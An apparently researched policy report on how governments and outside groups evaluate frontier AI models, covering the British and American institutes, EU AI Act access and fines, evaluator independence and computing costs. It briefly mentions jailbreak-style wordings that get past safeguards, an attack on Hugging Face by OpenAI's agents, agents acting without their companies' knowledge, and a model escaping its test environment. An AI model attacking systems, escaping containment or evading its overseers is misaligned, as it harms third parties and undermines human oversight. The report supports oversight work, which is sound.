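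The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, whereas the European Commission has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

Developers have agreed to testing often enough for the institute to find many vulnerabilities. In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several that the institute had found. A vulnerability might be a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. A government team that finds one can tell the developer, which can fix it before release. The team can also warn other parts of government. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect the country's computer networks. An outside evaluator under a confidentiality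 agreement might not be free to warn the government.

The institute also has unusually close links to ministers and the intelligence services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

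Neither system card listed any vulnerability found by the American institute. This is only weak evidence that the institute found none, because the developer writes the card and some findings may be secret. For the same reasons, the cards may omit some of what the British team found.

Britain also funds outside evaluators, including METR.

### The American institute and its agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most sources still use the older name.

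CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is to spend over two years. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI. It also has more than three times the staff.

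Congress may increase the budget. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

Like its British counterpart, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements. It signed the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

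Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that its testers can see what the models can do without them. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Few private evaluators could offer a developer the same combination of security and expertise.

### How CAISI lost influence in 2026

Three people headed CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

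In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt its public assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The White House had already made CAISI take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing models but stopped publishing the results.

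The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) moved authority towards the security agencies. It called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not assess a model's knowledge of virology, for example.

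CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the detailed framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell what developers had agreed to or how much CAISI would do.

The export-control order in June showed how little influence CAISI had. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the order took the model offline. According to Transformer, the order resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it. Transformer may be inclined to favour a stronger testing body, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports much of the field of AI safety. But the Journal's account of the dispute among officials also suggests that CAISI had little influence.

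The White House has asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, which has added to critics' fears about the centre's independence. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Scale AI as an authorised evaluator

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale mainly provides the data that developers use to train AI models. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale had already held a one-year contract with the Defense Department to develop ways to test language models.

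The scheme was to work as follows:

1. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would write the tests together, on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and programming.
2. A developer of any size could volunteer its model for testing.
3. Scale would run the tests.
4. The developer would decide whether to share the results with the American institute and similar bodies in other countries.

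Scale AI did not say in its announcement who would pay for the tests. It presented the scheme as a way to save governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure, which suggests that the institute did not expect to pay for each test. A developer might therefore have had to pay Scale.

The agreement gave the government only a small part of the developer's power. The institute chose Scale and helped write the tests, but a developer could decline to take them or keep a bad result to itself. Scale also had a conflict of interest, because the companies whose models it would test were potential buyers of its training data. In the formula for the cost of an adverse finding, any profit from those sales counts toward B, the profit from an evaluator's other business with the developer.

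The scheme would have been most useful to small developers. Until then, the institute had tested only large companies' models, and a start-up might welcome the chance to take one recognised test and show the result to several governments.

Scale promised further details within weeks, but the arrangement doesn't seem to have become central to the institute's work. NIST's account of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 mentions evaluators from across government but not Scale. Working with outsiders remained part of the institute's role after its name changed in 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that CAISI's new duties included voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI began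 working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

### Who should write which test

Under the Scale agreement, the government helped to write the tests and a company was to run them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, concentrate on the writing. They distinguish four approaches:

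- A government writes the evaluation itself.
- A government works with a contractor.
- An outside group writes it with a grant.
- The AI company writes it.

They then sort the candidates in two steps, using nine criteria, to find evaluation developers who are both capable and suitable. Capable candidates have the necessary skills and information. Suitability depends partly on conflicts of interest, which are most serious when a company writes the tests for its own models.

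Two invented cases show how this sorting might turn out. The first is a test of whether a model could break into a military network using a technique that only intelligence agencies know. A university laboratory or an AI company would usually fail the first step because its staff lack the security clearance to learn about the technique. This leaves the government and perhaps a contractor with cleared staff. At the second step, the government would reject the contractor if it also sold services to the model's developer.

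The second case is a test of whether an AI agent books a flight correctly. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether the final booking was right. An agent can make a serious mistake and still book the right flight, so an evaluator has to examine every step. The work is laborious but involves no secrets, and all four kinds of candidate could do it. The developer has a conflict of interest, and a government institute with few staff has more urgent work, so a grant to an outside group looks best.

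| Approach | Test that needs classified knowledge | Test of an agent that books flights |
|---|---|---|
| Government writes it | Best choice, since cleared staff can use the secret information | Possible, but takes scarce staff from other work |
| Government and contractor | Possible if the contractor has cleared staff and no business with the developer | Possible, but a contract may be more trouble than the task is worth |
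| Outside group with a grant | Rarely possible | Best choice |
| AI company | Rarely possible, and a conflict of interest | Possible, but a conflict of interest |

The first case also involves a conflict of interest for the government. If an intelligence agency uses the secret technique for its own spying, it may not want the developer or the public to learn that a model has discovered it. The agency best able to write the test would then have a reason to conceal the result.

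Thurnherr and colleagues note that writing a test and running it are sometimes hard to separate. The distinction matters because if a government pays for an excellent test but leaves the developer to run it, the developer decides when to run it and what to report, as it can with SecureBio's virology test.

### Public employees or outside experts

Clearances are the best reason for a government to use its own staff, and public accountability is the next best. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and uses them to set standards. Legislators can question its officials, and they can cut its budget or change its mandate if the answers are poor. This kind of accountability can be slow. In August 2026 members of Congress asked why CAISI had stopped publishing, and three months later it still had not resumed.

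Classified testing also limits accountability because the public can't check it, though it may be the only way to learn about some dangers. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A government could pay outside groups for unclassified tests on the condition that they publish the results, and use its own staff for classified tests.

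Pay is the usual objection to relying on public employees. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Some experts accept lower pay for the chance to influence policy, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But people on short tours take what they have learned with them when they leave, and some will go to work for the companies they tested.

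Outside evaluators can pay staff more than government agencies can, but a small government budget doesn't buy much of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a limited audit costs $600,000 and a continuous audit $5 million. At those prices, CAISI's regular annual budget of $10 million would buy about 16 limited audits or two continuous ones, leaving little or nothing for its own staff. With $100 million, it could buy continuous audits of five developers for $25 million and have $75 million left for its own testing. Private donors have committed $71 million to METR, about seven times CAISI's regular annual budget.

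People often say that government evaluators offer continuity because they don't have to win a new grant every two years. Funding in both countries supports this, since Britain's institute is getting more money and CAISI has received $10 million three years in a row. CAISI's leadership has been much less stable, but its staff kept testing models under three different heads.

An adaptation of the earlier formula shows how public money moves the pressure on an evaluator from one place to another. Let p₁ be the chance that a developer withdraws access after an adverse finding, and p₂ the chance that politicians withdraw the funding because the finding is unwelcome. If n is the number of years of work at stake, the expected loss is

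n × (p₁ × A + p₂ × F)

where A is again the yearly value of access and F is now the yearly public money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is four years, A is $1 million, p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 5%. An institute with a public budget of $10 million would expect to lose 4 × ($100,000 + $500,000), or $2.4 million, and $2 million of that would come from the politicians. An outside evaluator that got only $2 million a year from the government, and the rest from donors, would expect to lose 4 × ($100,000 + $100,000), or $800,000.

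Outside evaluators with several funders can therefore be harder for a government to intimidate than its own employees. The formula leaves out milder forms of pressure. A minister can tell civil servants not to publish, as American officials did with CAISI, but could do the same to a nonprofit only if a contract allowed it.

Contracts also have a drawback, because governments can be slow and awkward buyers. The British industry body techUK, in *Budget Bytes*, describes contract design as a persistent barrier for companies that want government work. A full competition for each evaluation would be too slow if it took six months and the developer planned to release its model in six weeks. An institute could avoid this by running one competition every few years to approve several evaluators on standard terms, and then ordering each test in a few days.

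### Promoting the industry and testing it

A government that wants its AI companies to succeed has a reason to test them leniently. In the United States, CAISI both tests the companies' models and promotes the industry. The Commerce Department calls it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, points out that CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and secure American dominance of international standards. A public report that an American model was unsafe could help foreign governments argue for the rules that CAISI is supposed to resist.

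Because the department's mission is economic growth, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The bill before the House would order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. Moving it to a security department would reduce the commercial conflict of interest but probably increase secrecy.

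Political bias can also hurt a company. An administration that removed a director partly because of his links to Anthropic might welcome a bad result for Anthropic more than one for its rivals. Companies also have views about who should test them. OpenAI has called for CAISI to get more money and responsibility. That support may be sincere, but developers also worry that national security officials would delay their releases, so a civilian body may suit them better.

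Britain's conflict of interest is less direct, because most leading developers are American. But its October budget plans combined AI security with support for industry. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury said the security spending would give investors confidence and help drive adoption of AI. According to techUK, the plans included £140 million for "Sovereign AI", mainly to help British AI companies, alongside the £120 million for the institute.

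The government will also accept up to £200 million in credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic for its new biosecurity programme. That is more than the institute's extra funding, and the institute tests both companies' models. The credits go to a different programme, so the institute wouldn't lose its budget if it annoyed either company. But ministers who needed the credits might be less eager to back the institute in a dispute with them.

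### Assignment from an approved list

A government institute could choose evaluators for developers without doing all the testing itself. It might proceed as follows:

1. The institute publishes its requirements for expertise, security and independence, and approves the evaluators that meet them.
2. A developer tells the institute that it plans to release a model, and gives it the access promised in their agreement.
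3. The institute keeps any test that needs classified knowledge for its own staff.
4. For each remaining test, it removes evaluators with a conflict of interest and picks one, either by judging their expertise or by a draw of the kind a pooled fund could use.
5. It pays the evaluator at a standard rate, and both the institute and the developer receive the full report.

This would let a small institute draw on many specialists. SecureBio could test a model's knowledge of biology while METR looked for signs that it might escape human control, and neither would need an invitation from the developer. The institute could repeat a few of the tests itself to check whether an evaluator had been lenient. It could offer evaluators public computing power as well as money.

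Neither the British nor the American institute appears to assign evaluators to developers. The British institute conducts tests itself and funds some outside groups. The American institute has authorised an evaluator but has not assigned it to a developer. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that someone accredit evaluators and broker relationships between them and AI companies. Even with a broker, a company could still refuse to work with an evaluator.

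American lawmakers have considered giving CAISI part of this role. The draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license private organisations to audit models, and required each frontier developer to retain one of them. As Transformer describes the draft, developers would not have had to follow their auditors' recommendations.

The June executive order contains a closer precedent for choosing outsiders jointly. Under its voluntary framework, developers can work with the government to select "trusted partners" that receive early access to covered models. These partners are meant to help secure critical infrastructure, not to evaluate the developer, but the government and developers could use a similar procedure to choose evaluators. CAISI could then add a clause to its existing agreements that lets an approved outsider test a model in CAISI's place.

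Such a clause would be much quicker to adopt than a new law, and the institute's security rules could also cover the outside staff. Developers might accept it because they already trust the institute with models that have no safeguards. But they signed these agreements voluntarily, and a company that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to hand over its next model.

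## Statutory access and appointed experts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a legal right to demand access to general-purpose AI models from companies that supply them in Europe. In Britain and the United States, a developer that dislikes an evaluator can decline to hand over its next model. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU right on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

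Until then, the Commission depended on developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, while the British institute had already tested it. OpenAI had volunteered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

### From a request for documents to a test

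The Act lets the Commission increase the pressure on a developer in stages:

1. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This stage is optional.
2. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and other information that it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
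3. If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting a board of the member states. The office can also start an evaluation to investigate a "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models.
4. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.
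5. The Commission demands access to the model and sets a deadline.
6. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for evaluations and allows much deeper access than most outsiders get. The European Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. It can also ask to change the state of the system while testing it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

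The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do. A developer that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them, and the Commission would then learn little from a second test.

The access is mainly to models and documents. Neither the two articles nor the evaluation rules mention interviews with staff, which METR used in its work on Anthropic. The Commission could put written questions to a company under Article 91, but the company would choose who drafted the answers.

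It is also unclear whether the right covers unreleased models. Some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The same article quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. On this reading, the Commission might have to wait for a release or such an escape before it could demand access to a model that the British institute had already tested by agreement.

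### The scientific panel

The AI Office can draw on a panel of outside scientists, who advise it, help develop tests and alert it to systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). They may not take instructions from anyone in this work. In June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

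The panel can prompt the Commission to consider an evaluation but can't order one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's 60 members, at least 31, to support a formal alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act on it.

To request a company's documents, the panel member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the leader and up to two contributors can read any documents the panel receives. The office can still refuse them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

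At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of one of the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 seats for everyone else. Each of those 30 countries should also have at least one member if it has a qualified applicant. These rules help make the panel legitimate across Europe, but they limit the choice of members, because many of the people with experience testing frontier models are American or British.

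### How the Commission pays and chooses its experts

Public money pays for the panel. Members receive a fee when they lead or contribute to a task the AI Office has requested, and the Commission can reimburse their travel. They can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide no fee for that, so a member who suspects a danger the office has not asked about would investigate it unpaid.

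The evaluation rules contain no clause on pay. But the experts would work on the Commission's behalf, and neither set of rules charges their fees to the developer. The Commission has three ways to choose them:

- It can publish a call for applicants and keep those who qualify on a standing list, from which it can appoint people without another competition.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
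- It can buy the work through public procurement.

If a model caused problems, the Commission could appoint experts much faster from a standing list or the panel than through a new tender. It already buys some outside advice, including from METR.

Developers cannot veto the appointment of an expert, but they can send the Commission reasoned objections. The Commission can end the appointment if the objections clearly prove that the expert is unqualified or not independent.

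The conflict rules cover at least the previous 12 months. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts in that period with the developer under evaluation or any other AI company. It must also consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. The inclusion of earlier appointments suggests that the drafters saw a risk in experts who depend on the Commission for repeat work.

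These are factors to weigh, and the rules don't say that any one of them disqualifies an expert. A strict approach would exclude much of the field. It would clearly exclude Accenture, which sells Claude projects, but also Apollo Research and Transluce, which have agreements with OpenAI, and METR, which has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. An academic with no such agreement would look more independent but might never have worked inside a frontier developer. The Commission will probably have to accept some experts with recent ties and disclose those ties.

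Panel members face a similar test throughout their terms. They can't work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the public can read their declarations of interest.

### What the public would learn

The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, except for anything that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". Experts who evaluate a model have no comparable duty to publish. They must keep sensitive information confidential, and the evaluation rules don't give them a right to publish their findings.

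The Commission would therefore largely control publication. METR can tell the public when it disagrees with one of Anthropic's redactions, but the rules give an appointed expert no such right. If an expert found a serious fault in an American model while the Commission was negotiating a trade dispute with the United States, the Commission might prefer to handle the fault quietly, and the expert could do little about it.

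The Commission has more power than Illinois officials to overrule a company's claims of secrecy. Once it has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can ask the company to justify each claim. If it thinks the public interest in disclosure is stronger, it can tell the company it intends to disclose the information. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision.

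### Fines for refusing access

A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If such a company expected an evaluation to cost it €200 million in delays and lost sales, refusing would make financial sense only if it thought the chance of the full fine was below one in three.

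The company may well expect less than the full fine, because the Commission must keep the amount proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. The company also gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. But in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. For a company racing its rivals, losing European customers for several months could be a worse threat than the fine.

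### Requests since August

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent evaluation. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received the first set.

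The Commission's main concern then became the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents at other developers. Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss them. Later that month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, though the formal step Punto Informatico reported was another request for information.

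On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

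Her last remark is a good argument for an evaluation, since a company can't describe in a document what it doesn't know. But no Article 92 evaluation appears to have begun by 9 November. Virkkunen said that day that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow.

### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

Most outside evaluation in Europe will probably take place without an order from the Commission. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

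A developer that signs agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model as well as its own staff, but it arranges this itself. As published in 2025, the Code allows it to do without outsiders in two cases:

- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through an adequate assessment.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

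The second exception is sensible because the field is so small that developers might otherwise be unable to comply. But the developer also sets the terms it offers evaluators. If it offered four days of access and reserved a broad right of redaction, good evaluators might decline, and the developer could then report that its search had failed. The AI Office would have to examine the terms offered as well as the outcome of the search.

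The Code is also vague about the depth of access. It calls for access that is adequate or appropriate to the task, but does not specify a number of days or a list of systems.

| | Evaluation ordered by the Commission | Evaluation arranged under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The Commission | The developer, a donor or the evaluator itself |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The Commission; the developer can object | The developer |
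| Who grants access? | The developer, under threat of a fine | The developer, within the Code's general terms |
| Who controls publication? | Mostly the Commission | Depends on the developer's agreement with the evaluator |

The AI Office is working on a system to make the developers' choices easier to judge, which would score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reported in October that the experts were generally positive but had questions about how to score financial independence.

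A score could have more effect than California's registry, because the AI Office also decides whether developers are complying with the Act. If the office treated an evaluation by a low-scoring firm as inadequate, developers would have a reason to avoid such firms. The office selected the workshop's participants partly for their experience of evaluating general-purpose models, so some of them were probably commenting on rules the office would later use to score them. This overlap is hard to avoid when so few people know the subject.

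### What legal access changes for an evaluator

The developer doesn't pay the fee of an expert appointed by the Commission and can't lawfully withdraw the expert's access. For that appointment, it therefore can't punish an adverse finding by taking away F or A in the formula p × n × (F + A).

An appointed evaluator may also have a voluntary pilot with the developer it evaluates. If it could lose that pilot after a harsh report to the Commission, it would still have a reason to be lenient. The Commission could avoid this by choosing experts without such pilots, though they would have somewhat less experience.

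The Commission can require access to a model, even if it has only a few people to test it. A pooled fund would have to ask for access however much money it had, so funding alone can't produce this kind of independence.

The Commission also needs technical skill to use its legal access. If it received a model's weights, it would need engineers who could run the model, remove its safeguards and tell a real failure from a badly designed test, and it would need a secure place for them to work. In September 2026, six weeks after enforcement began, the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

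Security matters because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings, since testing only its answers can miss hidden risks. They consider how evaluators could do this remotely while protecting both the developer's data and the evaluators' data. Remote access could let the developer keep the weights, but the evaluator would then depend on the developer's computers to run the test properly.

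Cooperation is hard to compel. An engineer who wants to help can quickly explain why a log has a gap or which of forty internal versions the company uses, while one told to do only what the law requires can hand over all forty without explanation. The Act punishes false and incomplete answers, but fining a company for being unhelpful would be difficult. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, so METR may get more cooperation from a voluntary agreement than the Commission could get from an order.

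### A right for evaluators themselves

Under the AI Act, the right of access belongs to the Commission. An outside group that suspects a model is dangerous can't invoke it and depends on the AI Office to take an interest. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), written before most of today's frontier evaluators existed, Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and argued that outside auditors also need institutional support, such as a board that accredits them and helps them get access.

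The EU already has a statutory access scheme for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, the platform must supply the data, although it can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security.

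A similar right for AI would let evaluators choose their own questions. A virologist could apply to test a model's knowledge of her field without an invitation from the developer or an order from the Commission. The duty to publish would also close the biggest gap in the Article 92 procedure. The main objection is that every additional group with deep access is another target for spies. A regulator could respond by giving most applicants only remote access to a model with its safeguards off, and reserving the weights for a few secure laboratories. It would also need to limit the number of requests. If 30 accredited groups each wanted 20 business days with a developer's models, that developer would have to support 600 business days of testing.

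Other proposals would protect researchers who test models without asking permission. Anyone can test a public model by opening an account, but the terms of use often forbid attempts to break its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

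*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing in good faith and disclosing faults responsibly. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a developer could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to those it suspends.

Both promises would be voluntary, so a developer could withdraw them after an embarrassing discovery unless a law made them binding. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith research into security flaws. That policy doesn't bind companies, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or for knowledge of viruses. A safe harbour would cost developers almost nothing and could protect hundreds of researchers who will never work inside a frontier developer.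 But it would cover only models the public can already use, and researchers would still have to pay for computing power.

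## Public computing for evaluators

Running a model costs money, even for an evaluator who has permission to test it. Models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a serious evaluation can involve thousands of long requests. Developers often supply this computing free, which amounts to a form of payment.

Computing for an evaluation can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore covered a major cost of an inquiry into its own agents. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

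Britain and the United States both offer researchers free time on public computers. This could replace some of what developers provide, depending on what the evaluator needs to run.

### Closed models, open models and the evaluator's own tools

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret, so the model runs only on the developer's machines or those of its cloud partner. An evaluator sends the model questions over the internet and gets answers back. A public supercomputer cannot run the model because it has no copy of it.

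If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a large enough computer can run and modify the model. An evaluator might train away the model's safeguards to find out what information it can give about viruses. The developer isn't involved and can't see the work.

Evaluators also need computers for their own tools, such as software that simulates a company network for a model to attack. FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics test run by the research institute Epoch AI, uses two sealed environments for each attempt. The model works in one, with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program in the other checks its proofs without using the developer's machines.

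A public computer can run open models and evaluators' tools. For a closed model, someone has to pay for usage, a law has to require the developer to provide it, or the developer has to place the weights in a secure public facility. The facility would give the evaluator the most independence, since public employees would control the machines. But the developer would have to hand over the weights, its most valuable asset, and the facility would need the same security and skilled engineers as the European Commission's planned test environments.

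### What Epoch's test cost

FrontierMath Erdős measures mathematical ability, not safety, but Epoch AI published its costs in unusual detail. The test has 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of usage. Epoch AI measures spending at each model's standard price (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), so another evaluator would pay about the same. Testing one model should cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300).

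The run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used much more. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch measured its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that seemed to stop at the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The 65 attempts that reached the limit and the three that ended earlier would together have cost about $36,000 to $38,000. An evaluator testing an unreleased model may not know what the work will cost, because the developer sets the price.

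Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost for Astra at over $220,000. Astra solved five problems at least once across all these attempts, but only two within the rules of the official run. It solved two of the other three in just one of three attempts each.

Repeated attempts also matter when testing for dangerous abilities. If a model can carry out a cyberattack one time in three, a single attempt has a 67% chance of failing, while ten independent attempts have less than a 2% chance of all failing. An evaluator that can afford only one attempt at each task is therefore more likely to report that a model is safe when it isn't. Epoch AI runs models four times on each problem in another of its mathematics tests, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026).

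The table compares these bills with the budget of a hypothetical evaluator that has $2 million a year.

| Work | Cost of usage | Share of a $2m budget |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt at each problem, $300 limit | $20,400 | 1% |
| Astra's official run at its actual prices | about $37,000 | 2% |
| Official runs of all five models that Epoch tested | about $119,000 | 6% |
| All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | over $220,000 | over 11% |
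| METR's Hugging Face investigation | about $400,000 | 20% |

The evaluator could easily pay for an official run. But examining four new models a year as thoroughly as Epoch examined Astra would cost at least $880,000 in usage, or 44% of its budget. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the evaluator could employ at most five people instead of ten. It would also need money for rent and its own computers.

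### Credits as a form of dependence

A developer that supplied this usage free would let the evaluator keep the other five employees. If the developer later stopped providing it, the evaluator would have to dismiss people or test less.

Credits can count as part of F, the yearly fee, in the formula p × n × (F + A). The earlier example used invented values of 25% for p, the chance that the developer drops the evaluator, and four years for n. With those values, credits worth $880,000 a year add 0.25 × 4 × $880,000 = $880,000 to the expected loss from publishing an adverse finding. An evaluator that refused all fees but accepted these credits would still have a large financial reason to avoid offending the developer.

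This overstates the problem if the evaluator uses the credits only to test that developer's models, because an evaluator that lost access would no longer have those tests to pay for. Credits for other research and programming, which METR also accepts, are closer to a donation, because the evaluator would otherwise buy the usage or do without. They may also cost the developer less than their list price, which would make them a cheap way for the developer to become important to an evaluator.

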